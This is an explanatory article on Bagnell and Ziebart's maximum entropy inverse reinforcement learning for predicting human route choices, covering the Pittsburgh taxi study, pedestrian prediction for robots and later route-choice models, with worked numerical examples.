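# J. Andrew Bagnell and Brian Ziebart on predicting human route choices and the principle of maximum causal entropy

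## Background: recovering people's costs from the paths they choose

Between 2008 and 2013, roboticist J. Andrew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon University, his doctoral student Brian Ziebart and their co-authors built models that infer what people are trying to do from the paths they take. The models take a record of movement, such as a taxi's GPS trace, and produce a set of costs, such as how much a driver minds a mile of local street compared with a mile of highway. A program can use those costs to estimate the driver's next turn, the rest of the route and the destination.

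Bagnell and Anind Dey, also at Carnegie Mellon, co-advised Ziebart's doctorate, which Ziebart finished in December 2010, according to Ziebart's Carnegie Mellon homepage. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, July 2008) introduced the basic path model and tested it on taxi routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, September 2008) added traffic reports and time of day, and named the resulting model PROCAB, for Probabilistically Reasoning from Observed Context-Aware Behavior. *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009) predicted where people would walk so that a mobile robot could keep out of their way. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the approach to settings where random events occur between decisions. Ziebart's thesis and an April 2013 journal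 article, *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, develop that extension at length.

Bagnell later co-founded the self-driving company Aurora, and Ziebart became a professor at the University of Illinois Chicago. In 2024, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave the July 2008 paper its Classic Paper Award, which goes to the most influential work from a past conference.

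These papers all address whether a model can learn why people choose a path, so that it can predict their choices in places and for goals it has not seen. A table of past turns can show that drivers usually go straight at a certain intersection, but it can't predict what they will do at an intersection that no one in the data crossed. The assumption that everyone takes the fastest route can be applied to new places, but it describes drivers poorly. Ziebart and colleagues cite earlier research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes, from 102 drivers, were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. So they set out to learn the costs from drivers' behavior.

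### A driver in a road network

The models describe the driver's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice that consists of states, actions, the states that actions lead to, and a cost or reward for each action. For a driver, each road segment is a state and each move from one segment to the next is an action. The destination is a state where costs stop accumulating. Roads are an easy case because a left turn reliably puts the car on the street to the left. When the outcome of an action is partly random, the July 2008 paper offers only an approximation. The later work on causal entropy addressed this limitation.

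A feature is a measurable property of an action or path, such as miles of highway or number of hard left turns. Each feature has a cost weight, the number that says how much one unit of the feature adds to the cost of a path. The total is a plain weighted sum:

cost(path) = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

Suppose a driver's weights are 1 per mile of highway, 2 per mile of local street and 0.5 per hard left turn. A route with four highway miles, one local mile and two hard lefts costs 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A route with three local miles and no hard lefts costs 6, so a driver who wants the lowest total takes the local streets. If the local-street weight rises to 4, the highway route has the lower cost, 9 against 12.

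Route-planning software solves this forward problem by taking the weights and finding the path. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the costs or rewards that explain observed behavior (a reward is a negative cost). The control theorist Rudolf Kalman studied a version of this problem before it had that name, asking in 1964 when a given linear controller is optimal for some cost. Partly for that reason, Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, prefers the older term "inverse optimal control" for the same problem. He also points out that reinforcement learning usually means learning to act in a world whose workings are unknown, whereas here the modeler has the road map and lacks only the costs.

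The weights belong to kinds of road and kinds of turn, so a weight learned in one neighborhood applies in another, and the model may be able to predict routes in new places. The weights also stay fixed when the destination changes. If a road becomes congested, its cost goes up and the alternatives become more likely, without any need to relearn anything about the other roads. A model that stores the probability of each turn directly would need separate numbers for every destination and every state of the traffic, since a driver's choice at each turn depends on conditions several turns ahead.

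Ziebart and colleagues explicitly assume that the weights do not depend on the goal. This is convenient, but it is also an assumption about people, and it might not hold for a driver who is late for a flight. Ziebart and colleagues also write about modeling the reasons for actions, but only in a limited sense, since they grant that the model does not understand that one route is more stressful than another. It can learn to copy a driver's avoidance of stressful routes if that avoidance is reflected in the features.

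### Too many answers, or no useful one

The inverse problem is ill-posed, meaning that more than one set of cost weights fits the data. If every weight is zero, every route has zero cost, so whatever the driver did was optimal. Doubling all the weights leaves the lowest-cost route unchanged. There are usually also many substantially different weightings that rank the same route first. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this degeneracy as the central difficulty of the field. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing, among all the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behavior as sharply as possible from its alternatives.

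Real drivers create the opposite problem. A driver who misses a turn and circles the block covers more road and makes more turns than the direct route requires. If no feature has a negative cost, the only weights that make this detour optimal are those that put zero on everything in the loop. If a driver takes different routes to work on Monday and Tuesday under the same conditions, both can be optimal only if their costs are exactly equal. Sensible driving can also look suboptimal when a driver avoids potholes that the map doesn't record. Bagnell calls it unreasonable to believe that a human teacher is truly optimal for some simple Markov decision process, so a method that requires exact optimality can return weights that explain nothing about the driver's choices.

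### Matching what the driver did

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can imitate a driver without knowing the true weights. Cost is a weighted sum of features, so the expected cost of a way of behaving is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. Two ways of behaving with equal expected totals therefore have equal expected cost, whatever the weights are. This means that a learner that matches the driver's expected totals does as well as the driver under the driver's own weights. If the totals are only nearly equal, the expected costs are nearly equal too, and Abbeel and Ng bound the difference.

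Feature matching requires the model's expected feature totals to equal those in the observed behavior. It assumes that the driver's real costs are a weighted sum of the listed features, but not that the driver is optimal. Abbeel and Ng show that the guarantee weakens in proportion to what the list leaves out. They also state that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward.

Matching is too weak a requirement for predicting people, because very different behavior can produce the same totals. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month of trips. A model of the driver should produce 136.3 interstate miles and 12 bridges in expectation, for the same starting points and destinations. An unrealistic model could do this by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip driving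 in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges. Abbeel and Ng's method returns a set of policies (rules for choosing actions) and can mix them by drawing one at random at the start of each trip. Many different mixtures produce the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng give no rule for choosing among them based on how realistic they are.

### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and his co-authors took their rule from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 proposed the principle of maximum entropy, which is to use the probability distribution that agrees with what you know and is otherwise as uncertain as possible. Entropy, the sum of −P log P over all the possibilities, measures this uncertainty and is highest when the probability is spread evenly. The absurd driver has very low entropy because nearly all the interstate mileage is in a single trip. Spreading the same mileage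 over the many trips where an interstate is a plausible choice raises the entropy without changing the totals.

The formula for the winning distribution follows from a standard piece of calculus. The task is to make entropy as large as possible while holding each feature total at its observed value. Lagrange's method handles the constraints by putting a price on each feature. At the maximum, the logarithm of a path's probability equals minus the summed price of its features, plus a constant that is the same for every path between the same two points. The prices are the cost weights. Undo the logarithm, choose the constant so that the probabilities add up to one, and the result is the maximum entropy path model:

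P(path) = e^(−cost(path)) / Σ e^(−cost(other path)), where the sum runs over all the available paths, including the path itself.

Take three routes from home to a store, with costs of 2, 3 and 3. The exponentials of the negated costs are about 0.135, 0.050 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 0.235, gives probabilities of about 57.6%, 21.2% and 21.2%. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by e, or about 2.7, relative to its rivals. Adding 10 to all three costs leaves the probabilities unchanged, but doubling the costs to 4, 6 and 6 raises the cheapest route's probability to about 79%. The size of the weights therefore now reflects how consistently the driver picks the cheaper route. The all-zero answer is also less attractive, because it gives each route a probability of one third, which a few weeks of driving can show to be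 wrong.

Imperfect behavior doesn't contradict the model, because every available route has some probability. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues list several possible reasons why choices look random, including that the driver has information the observer lacks and that the driver's choices really are somewhat random. A route probability of 21.2% doesn't show which of these is the reason.

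The model assigns probability to whole routes, so the probability of a turn at an intersection is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes that begin with it. Some earlier turn-by-turn models compared only the turns available at each intersection, scoring each turn by the best route that could follow. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. A turn-by-turn model splits the probability evenly at the first fork and again at the second, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The turn-by-turn probabilities are different for the return trip from B to A, even though the routes are the same.

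### Adjusting the weights

To learn the weights, the program starts with a guess, computes the feature totals that the guess predicts, and compares them with the totals from the driver's actual routes. It raises a feature's cost if the predicted total is too high and lowers it if the total is too low, repeating this until the totals agree.

Suppose the three routes to the store differ only in their number of hard left turns. The first has two, and the others have three each. With a starting weight of 1 per turn, the model's average is about 2.42 hard lefts per trip. Over ten trips, the driver takes the first route eight times and each of the others once, for an average of 2.2. The model's average is too high, so the weight goes up. At a weight of about 2.08, the route probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, the predicted average matches the driver's 2.2, and learning stops.

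The same weight also gives the driver's ten trips the highest probability. The log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability a model gave to what happened, rises from about −0.75 at the starting weight to about −0.64 (closer to zero is better). For the exponential formula, matching the features and maximizing the likelihood of the data are always the same calculation. When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no false peaks where the search could get stuck.

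In a city, the sum over all paths is hard to compute because the number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. Working backward from the destination, their program gives each road segment a number, the sum of e^(−cost) over all the ways of finishing the trip from there, computed from the numbers of the neighboring segments. A forward pass from the starting point does the same for all the ways of reaching each segment. To find the expected number of times a driver makes a given move, the program multiplies the forward number at the move's start, e^(−cost) of the move, and the backward number at its end, then divides by the sum over all paths from the starting point to the destination. A driver could in principle circle forever, and if the costs are too low, the sum over ever longer paths does not converge, so in practice the program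 considers only paths of limited length.

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) had dealt with the ambiguity differently, by looking for weights under which the demonstrated path beats every alternative by a margin. The margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstrated path, and the method penalizes weights that fall short of it. The method predicts a best path but gives no probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues, again including Bagnell, objected that it works poorly when no single set of weights makes the demonstrated path both optimal and clearly better than the rest. They say this happens quite often when the driver is imperfect or the map is incomplete.

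## Records of real driving: the Pittsburgh taxi study

To find out how much drivers' preferences vary, Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh. Each student looked at four maps with a familiar start and destination and picked a favorite marked route for each of six situations, such as morning rush hour, midnight and just after a snowfall. The students disagreed most about the trip they knew best. It had seven marked routes, and no more than 8 of the 21 students (38%) chose the same one in any situation. Only six students chose the same route for all six situations. Four commercial route planners also differed in their recommendations, and two of them, Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint, recommended a route that at most two students chose in any situation.

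The routes varied too much for a model to predict every one correctly, so *Navigate Like a Cabbie* aimed to put as much probability as possible on the routes that drivers actually take.

### The drivers and the features

The researchers recruited 25 Yellow Cab drivers, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years, and gave them GPS loggers for three months. The loggers recorded a position every 6 to 10 seconds while the taxi was moving, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. A program matched these noisy positions to a map of about 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. It then split the traces into trips wherever a taxi stood still for long enough. This is error-prone with taxis, because letting out a passenger can take no longer than waiting at a red light. The researchers also discarded trips that were too short, noisy or circular, which excluded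 some of the wandering that makes human driving hard to explain. In the July 2008 version of the study, they discarded roughly 30% of about 13,000 trips.

The researchers described each route by its miles of road, broken down by speed, type and number of lanes, and by how many turns of each kind it had, from hard lefts to U-turns. When asked what influenced their choices, the taxi drivers rated accidents, construction and time of day highest. So the researchers added reports of accidents, congestion and closures, which they collected from Yahoo's traffic service every 15 minutes. They accounted for time of day by duplicating features. For example, interstate miles during the morning rush had their own weight, so the model could learn that drivers avoid the interstate only during that period.

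Each road segment also had its own feature, so the model could rate a particular street as more or less desirable than its type and speed would suggest. With so many weights, the model could memorize the training routes, so the learning program penalized large weights. It learned one set of weights for all 25 drivers from 80% of the routes, and the researchers tested the model on the other 20%.

### Summing over every route

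A map with five one-way roads shows how the backward and forward passes add up all the routes without listing them. A driver is going from S to T, and the junctions between them are P and Q. Each road has a factor, e^(−cost), and multiplying the factors along a route gives e^(−cost) for the whole route. The factors are 0.5 for the road from S to P, 0.2 for S to Q, 0.5 for P to Q, 0.2 for P to T and 0.5 for Q to T.

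The backward pass starts with the number 1 at T and works toward S:

- Q: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- P: 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45
- S: 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.325

The factors of the three routes (0.1, 0.125 and 0.1) also add up to 0.325. Routes that begin with the turn toward P account for 0.225 of this total, so the model gives that turn a probability of 0.225/0.325, or about 69%.

The forward pass starts with 1 at S and gives 0.5 at P and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45 at Q. The expected use of the road from P to Q is the product of the forward number at P, the road's factor and the backward number at Q, divided by the total for all routes. This is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.325, or about 38%. Multiplying each road's expected use by its features and adding up the results gives the predicted feature totals.

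Listing the routes would work just as well if there were only three. But a trip with 20 successive choices between two parallel streets has over a million possible routes and only 40 streets. Each pass handles every street once, so it takes 40 multiplications.

### Working out where a driver is going

The same sums let the model infer a destination from the first part of a trip. Bayes' rule says that the probability of a destination, given the route so far, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that someone going there would have started this way. For a driver who set out from A and is now at B, this becomes:

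P(destination | route from A to B) ∝ P(destination) × (sum over paths from B to the destination) / (sum over paths from A to the destination)

The cost of the stretch from A to B is the same for every destination, so it drops out.

Suppose a driver has gone from A to B and could be heading to X or Y, with equal priors. The path sum to X is 0.10 from A and 0.15 from B, a ratio of 1.5, so driving to B has brought X closer. The path sum to Y is 0.10 from A and 0.02 from B, a ratio of 0.2. The probability of X is therefore 1.5/(1.5 + 0.2), or about 88%. If trips from A ended at Y five times as often as at X, the probability of X would drop to 60%. The researchers based their priors on where the training trips from each starting area had ended.

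### Results against rival methods

The study compared PROCAB's predictions of the next turn mainly with those of Markov models, which count what drivers did before in matching circumstances. The test covered 55,725 decisions at intersections with more than one option. Given the destination, PROCAB predicted 93.2% of the turns correctly, or 91.0% without data on traffic and time of day. The best Markov model, which used the last five road segments, reached 86.2%. It was not given the destination, so the comparison is somewhat uneven, but a Markov model that was given the destination did no better. Its accuracy fell from 85.8% to 59.3% as the researchers described the destination more precisely, because fewer past decisions matched. This is good evidence that learning the costs drivers assign to roads predicts turns better than storing past turns does.

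Given a trip's start and destination, PROCAB predicted a whole route that on average shared 82.6% of its distance with the real route, compared with 72.5% for the fastest route and about 62% for the Markov models. Its prediction matched at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips, compared with 44.0% for the fastest route. Some of the gap may come from better information, because PROCAB used live traffic reports while the fastest-route planner estimated travel times only from distance and speed category.

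Predicting the destination was harder. The strongest rival was Predestination, a system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz that divides the map into cells and assumes that drivers head fairly efficiently toward their goal. This table gives the average error in kilometers on 1,881 trips, with the best-performing version of each rival at each point:

| Share of trip observed | PROCAB | Predestination | Markov model |
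|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.70 | 7.74 | 9.31 |
| 20% | 5.81 | 7.26 | 8.50 |
| 40% | 5.01 | 5.17 | 7.91 |
| 60% | 4.70 | 4.46 | 7.58 |
| 80% | 3.98 | 3.95 | 6.94 |
| 90% | 3.32 | 3.69 | 6.40 |

PROCAB was ahead early in the trip and at the very end, but had no lead at 60% or 80%. Its figures here are for the probability-weighted average of all possible destinations, which may not itself be a plausible destination. When the researchers used the single most probable destination instead, PROCAB's error after 10% of the trip was 11.18 km, worse than Predestination's 7.98 km on the same basis. PROCAB's probabilities were roughly right overall, but the destination it rated most probable early in a trip was a poor prediction. The researchers also put Predestination at a disadvantage by giving it a simpler prior than the original system had.

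The July 2008 paper compared the basic path model with other ways of learning costs from the same taxi data. Ziebart and colleagues trained on only 20% of the trips and tested on 7,403 others, using 22 road and turn features, with no traffic reports and no weights for particular segments. The path model matched at least 90% of the distance on 52.98% of trips, compared with 46.56% for maximum margin planning. The figure for a Boltzmann action model, one of the turn-by-turn models, was 50.37%, or 50.75% when the researchers used its learned weights to find the lowest-cost route.

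The fastest route did about equally well in both studies (43.12% and 44.0%), so the two tests were probably similarly difficult. PROCAB's higher score of 61.0% could come from traffic and time of day, from the segment weights or from training on four times the share of trips. Only the turn test isolates the effect of context, which was 2.2 percentage points.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the July 2008 algorithm computes the expected visits to each state only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. They wrote an exact version and tested both on taxi trips from Porto, Portugal, using a map of 292,604 road segments. The exact version predicted routes best, while the 2008 algorithm did much worse than predicting the shortest route. In Pittsburgh, by contrast, the path model beat every rival. The Pittsburgh researchers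 considered only a smaller set of reasonably good paths, which may have hidden the error. Snoswell and colleagues' proof does not cover PROCAB's version of the passes.

### What the weights stand for

PROCAB predicts well, but its weights may not describe anyone's preferences. The student survey found large differences between people, yet the taxi model uses a single set of weights for 25 drivers. If half of them love the interstate and half avoid it, the pooled weight could make drivers look mildly indifferent when none of them is. Ziebart and colleagues pointed out that the same program can learn separate weights for each driver, but they did not report doing so.

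The test also used the same drivers and city as the training, so it hardly shows whether the weights carry over to new places. The segment features make this worse. If drivers often use a certain street out of habit or because it passes a taxi stand, the model can give that street a low cost without learning anything that applies elsewhere. The July 2008 results are better evidence of general preferences, even though the scores are lower, because all 22 features describe kinds of road and turn.

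### Routes that overlap

The path model has a weakness when routes overlap. Suppose three routes across a river have equal costs. One goes through a tunnel, and the other two cross the same bridge and differ only in which side of one block they take afterward. The model gives each route a third of the probability, so the bridge gets two thirds. A driver with no preference between the bridge and the tunnel would more plausibly take each half the time. Adding another side street beyond the bridge to the map would raise the bridge's share further, even though nothing about the drivers had changed.

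This is the same pattern as in the A-to-B example that Ziebart and colleagues used to argue for the path model. Equal shares make sense if the three routes are really distinct, but if two of them are nearly the same, the turn-by-turn split of 50%, 25% and 25% makes more sense.

Transport researchers had long worked on this problem, which they call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio between two routes' probabilities stays the same no matter what other routes exist. In 2013, Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues introduced a route model called recursive logit. At each junction, the driver picks the road with the highest sum of its immediate appeal, the value of the junction it leads to, and a random term for everything the researcher can't see. A junction's value is soft, meaning it is computed with a log-sum-exp over the roads instead of a maximum. *Constrained Recursive Logit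 for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) places the model in dynamic discrete choice, a family of models that economists have used since the 1980s.

Recursive logit starts from different assumptions about people but leads to the same formula. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, set out the conditions under which its route probabilities equal those of the maximum entropy path model. The plain version therefore has the same problem with the bridge. Fosgerau and colleagues also offered a correction, which adds the expected traffic on each road as a feature so that the model can penalize roads shared by many routes. A program has to recompute this feature for every pair of origin and destination, according to *Incorporating graph neural network into route choice model* (2025).

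Nested recursive logit, from 2015, lets the size of the random term differ from place to place. If the random term is the same size after the bridge as at the river, the bridge's share is 2/(2 + 1), the original two thirds. If it is a tenth as large after the bridge, the share falls to 2^0.1 / (2^0.1 + 1), or about 52%. This solves the example, but researchers have to estimate the extra sizes from data.

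### From Pittsburgh to Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) report the largest test of these methods so far in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned costs from about 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. Their final model matched the driver's exact route on 49.6% of car trips worldwide. A baseline that used travel time plus hand-tuned penalties matched 42.8%, so the relative gain was about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of cities, the gain was about 24%.

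They also compared the older learning methods on car trips in nine metropolitan areas, where the hand-tuned baseline got 42.7% of routes exactly right:

| Costs learned for | Maximum margin | Boltzmann action model | Path model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of road | 42.4% | 45.2% | 45.2% |
| Each road segment | 48.5% | 49.0% | 49.2% |
| Both, with a neural network | 46.8% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

The path model still beat maximum margin planning, but its lead over the Boltzmann model, about two points in Pittsburgh, had nearly disappeared. The top method, at 50.3%, was a hybrid that sums over all paths for the first ten steps and then follows the single best route. It also trained 70% faster than the path model. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing many options nearby and approximating the rest, but a gain of 0.2 points is weak evidence for that idea.

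Separate costs for each segment helped much more than costs for kinds of road, but one example suggests why segment costs are hard to interpret as preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the segment's learned cost was useful for navigation because it compensated for the map's error. Segment costs also made the path model's probabilities worse when the researchers used them without the neural network. The log-likelihood fell from −4.4 to −26.7, although the share of correct routes rose.

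Models trained for one region did worse in others, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences. This counts against the hope that one set of weights would work everywhere. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, so many were presumably following a route Google had proposed. Tran and colleagues also point out that routes selected by a platform need not reflect what the population prefers.

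More recent work tries to learn individual drivers' preferences. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, used 131,792 trips in Seoul. Their neural network estimates a score for how undesirable each road seems to a particular driver on a particular trip, based on traffic, time, place and how smoothly the driver drove on earlier days. The program then picks the route with the lowest total score. It reproduced routes better than the route-choice models they compared it with.

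The 2008 path model accounts for imperfect driving by assuming shared costs and letting drivers deviate from the lowest-cost route. The Seoul model instead assumes that drivers always take the lowest-cost route and lets the costs vary. This brings back the old ambiguity about which costs are right. Kim and colleagues deal with it by pulling the costs toward measured travel times, so the "perceived" costs depend partly on that choice. They also acknowledge that they can't tell how far navigation software guided any given trip.

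Tran and colleagues describe how hard it is to infer a driver's reasons from a single detour. A driver who avoids a toll road might dislike the price, be rushing to meet a school deadline or not know the road is there, and a gap in the GPS record could look the same. Separating these explanations would take data from before and after a real change, such as a new toll or a closed bridge, and they found little evidence of that kind. The closest they report to a test in new places is a 2023 study of Shanghai taxis, in which a learned reward predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data, though within the same city.

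## Tracked pedestrians and a robot that avoids them

A robot that shares an office with people needs to predict where they will be over the next several seconds. The simplest method assumes that each person will keep walking in a straight line at their current speed, which fails when someone turns toward a door or walks around a desk. In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) used the approach from the taxi study. They assumed that people walk efficiently toward a destination and learned a cost function that explains the paths people had taken.

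Indoors there is no road network, so the researchers have to create a substitute. Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues (2009) did this for an office in *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning*, a companion study by seven of the same nine authors. They followed pedestrians with a laser-based tracker, recorded the outline of the room and the objects in it, and divided the floor into cells 15 cm square. Each cell is a state, and each step to another cell is an action.

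One feature marks whether a cell contains an object. The others come from blurring the laser map, which spreads each obstacle's value over the cells around it, so an empty cell beside a desk has a higher value than an empty cell two meters away. By combining narrow and wide blurs, the model can learn how quickly the cost of walking near an obstacle falls with distance. The formula from the taxi study turns these costs into a probability for every route across the floor to a given destination.

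### From a prediction to a robot's path

The robot usually doesn't know where a person is going, but it can estimate the probability of each destination by applying Bayes' rule to the path so far, as with the taxis, and then average its predictions over the destinations. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the person is going to the kitchen and a 30% chance that they are going to the exit. If they would cross a certain cell with probability 60% on the way to the kitchen and 10% on the way to the exit, the overall probability that they cross it is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%.

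This is the probability that the person crosses the cell at some point, but the robot is in the way only if it is there at the same moment. To add timing, a program can start with all the probability on the person's current cell and move it forward one step at a time. If the model gives an 80% chance of a step forward and a 20% chance of a step left, those are the probabilities that the person is in each of those two cells after one step. Repeating the calculation from each cell gives the probabilities after two steps, and so on. The program does this for each destination and averages the results.

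Ziebart and colleagues wanted the robot to balance its travel time against disruption to pedestrians. A simple way to do this is to add a penalty, in seconds, for each expected encounter. Suppose the direct route takes 10 seconds with a 40% chance of getting in someone's way, and a detour takes 13 seconds with a 5% chance. With a penalty of 5 seconds, the direct route totals 10 + 2 = 12 seconds and the detour 13.25, so the robot takes the direct route. With a penalty of 20 seconds, the totals are 18 and 14, so it takes the detour.

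Planning in both space and time takes a lot of computation because every cell at every moment is a separate state. A floor of 10,000 cells over 100 time steps has a million states. An incremental planner can avoid this by first finding the best path on the ordinary floor map and checking where the robot would probably meet someone. It then adds a penalty for passing through those places and plans again. The 2009 study used an incremental planner and measured an improvement in the robot's paths, according to the abstract on Ziebart's homepage. A Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute project page describes the group's predictions as more accurate than those of typical linear models.

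### When the furniture moves

Earlier robots learned typical motion patterns from recorded tracks, for example by grouping the tracks that people took between desks and other resting places. If someone moves a table onto one of these tracks, the stored pattern still runs through it. A model with learned weights for features of the map, such as closeness to obstacles, can recompute the features from the new map, keep the weights, and find routes around the table. The same procedure works in another building, provided that people there mind walking close to obstacles about as much as people in the first building.

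Destinations are harder to carry over to a new building. The weights don't encode where the coffee machine is, and the robot has no record of where people there tend to stop. Someone has to supply a list of likely destinations, or the robot has to watch people for a while. According to the Robotics Institute page, the predictions can adapt to new environments with "little or no additional training data," which seems more plausible for the costs than for the destinations.

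Ziebart and colleagues present this generality as the advantage of their approach, but the improvement they highlight is in the robot's paths. Ratliff and colleagues trained and tested their pedestrian model in the same office. Neither result directly measures how well the costs transfer to another building. Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), lists weeks of indoor movement data among its tests, but more data from one place wouldn't show how well the costs transfer either.

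### Adding momentum

If a state is only a position, the model predicts the same next step for everyone in the same cell with the same destination, even if one person arrived from the west and another from the south. The direction they are already moving in matters because people rarely turn sharply at full walking speed.

Including recent moves in the state is the obvious solution, but the number of states grows quickly as more moves are included. On the Pittsburgh road map, Ratliff and colleagues counted 315,704 states when each included only the driver's last decision, and 23,281,701 when each included the last five.

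Their alternative, inverse optimal heuristic control, leaves the planner with the small map and brings in recent movement only when scoring the next action:

P(action) ∝ e^(−(local score + cost of the action + lowest cost from there to the destination))

An ordinary route planner can compute the last term, called the cost-to-go. The local score is a weighted sum of features of the immediate situation. These can include recent moves because the planner doesn't have to account for them when it computes the cost-to-go. Using the local score alone would be behavioral cloning, which predicts actions directly from observations without considering where they lead. For pedestrians, the local features were the angles between the current step and previous ones.

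Suppose a person can continue forward or turn left, and both options have a total planning cost of 5. Without a local score, each has a probability of 50%. If turning left adds a local score of 1, the probability of going forward rises to about 73%. But if the left turn also leads to a much shorter route, with a planning cost of 3, its total is only 4, and the probability of turning is about 73%. The model therefore favors going forward unless turning shortens the route enough to outweigh the local score.

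This method lacks some advantages of the 2008 path model. It scores each action by the single best route that follows, like the turn-by-turn models that Ziebart and colleagues had criticized. It also accounts for momentum only in the next step, so the planner can choose a route with an awkward turn further along.

Learning is less reliable in theory too, because the likelihood can have false peaks. For the planning part alone, Ratliff and colleagues prove that the training loss (the negative log-likelihood of a path) stays close to a convex function, which has no false minima. The gap is at most the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of available actions. For a path of 50 steps with eight possible moves at each, that is about 104, the same as the loss from guessing every move at random, so the guarantee is weak for long paths. In their experiments, though, learning was robust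 to different starting weights. They suggest learning the planner's costs first, then the local weights, and finally adjusting both together.

The pedestrian experiment used 20 tracks for training and 20 others for testing. The model with angle features gave the test tracks a higher likelihood than the same model without them. Ratliff and colleagues show the gain only as a curve, and they did not compare the result with the whole-path model or with straight-line prediction. The gain supports the idea that direction of movement matters, but we can't tell from 40 tracks in one office how much it matters elsewhere.

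The taxi test was much larger, with over 55,000 turns, and the destinations were known. It added two local features: whether the driver had already used a road segment on this trip, and whether the segment led to an intersection the driver had already encountered.

| Model | Correct turns | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Markov model | 86.2% | −0.319 |
| Path model, with segment costs | 91.0% | −0.240 |
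| Turn-by-turn model, kinds of road only | 88.8% | −0.319 |
| The same, with local features | 90.8% | −0.246 |
| Turn-by-turn model, with segment costs | 89.9% | −0.294 |
| The same, with local features | 91.9% | −0.226 |

The two local features raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, while separate costs for every road segment raised it by only 1.1. The combined model also beat the path model, although PROCAB with traffic and time of day had done even better, at 93.2%.

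These gains make the learned costs harder to interpret. Ratliff and colleagues explain that learning can favor the local score, the planner or a mixture, depending on what represents the data best. The cost weights therefore depend partly on which local features the researchers include. A person may keep walking straight because of momentum or because a destination lies ahead, and the model can give these two explanations different weights. In 2011, Ziebart combined the two kinds of estimate in a single maximum entropy method, partly to learn which predicts better in different parts of a decision problem.

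### People who react to one another

A more basic limitation of the pedestrian model is that it predicts each person's route as if nobody else were moving. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, each usually steps aside, but the model may predict that both will walk down the middle. People also make room for a robot. If the robot's planner ignores this, it can treat every path through a dense crowd as blocked and stop the robot, even though people would have let it through.

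One response is to treat the crowd as part of the environment. In 2010, researchers extended maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to preferences that depend on the density and flow of people. A robot can't observe the whole crowd, so their program estimated density and flow as the robot moved. It used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that fills in unknown values from nearby measurements. The researchers tested the program in a crowd simulator, which allowed controlled experiments. But the simulated people followed programmed preferences, so the test can't show that real pedestrians have such preferences.

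This still doesn't capture how people respond to the robot's own movements. Other researchers have argued that safe and efficient navigation in dense crowds requires a model of cooperation, in which the robot predicts its own path and everyone else's together. In 2012, a group applied maximum entropy learning to such joint paths and used the method on a real robot. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the social forces model, which treats pedestrians roughly like particles that attract and repel one another.

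In 2017, Wei-Chiu Ma and colleagues kept a separate planner for each pedestrian but made the pedestrians react to one another through fictitious play, a procedure from game theory. The program predicts a path for each pedestrian, then repeatedly revises each path in response to the average of its earlier predictions for the others. Each person still has a destination and route preferences, but the best route now depends on what the others are likely to do. Ziebart and Bagnell also worked on games with several players, though with simulated agents.

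A model of interaction must still represent people's preferences accurately. A single cost function for everyone works reasonably well in sparse crowds, but it can fail in dense ones, where people with different objectives affect one another's paths.

### Goals and planning in newer predictors

Many newer predictors are neural networks trained on recorded tracks. They can learn interactions that are hard to write down as features, but small errors can accumulate when they predict far ahead. *Goal Driven Long Term Trajectory Prediction* (2021) addresses this using a network with two connected parts, one for the pedestrian's goal and one for the movement toward it. This design keeps the explicit goal but replaces the conventional planner with the network.

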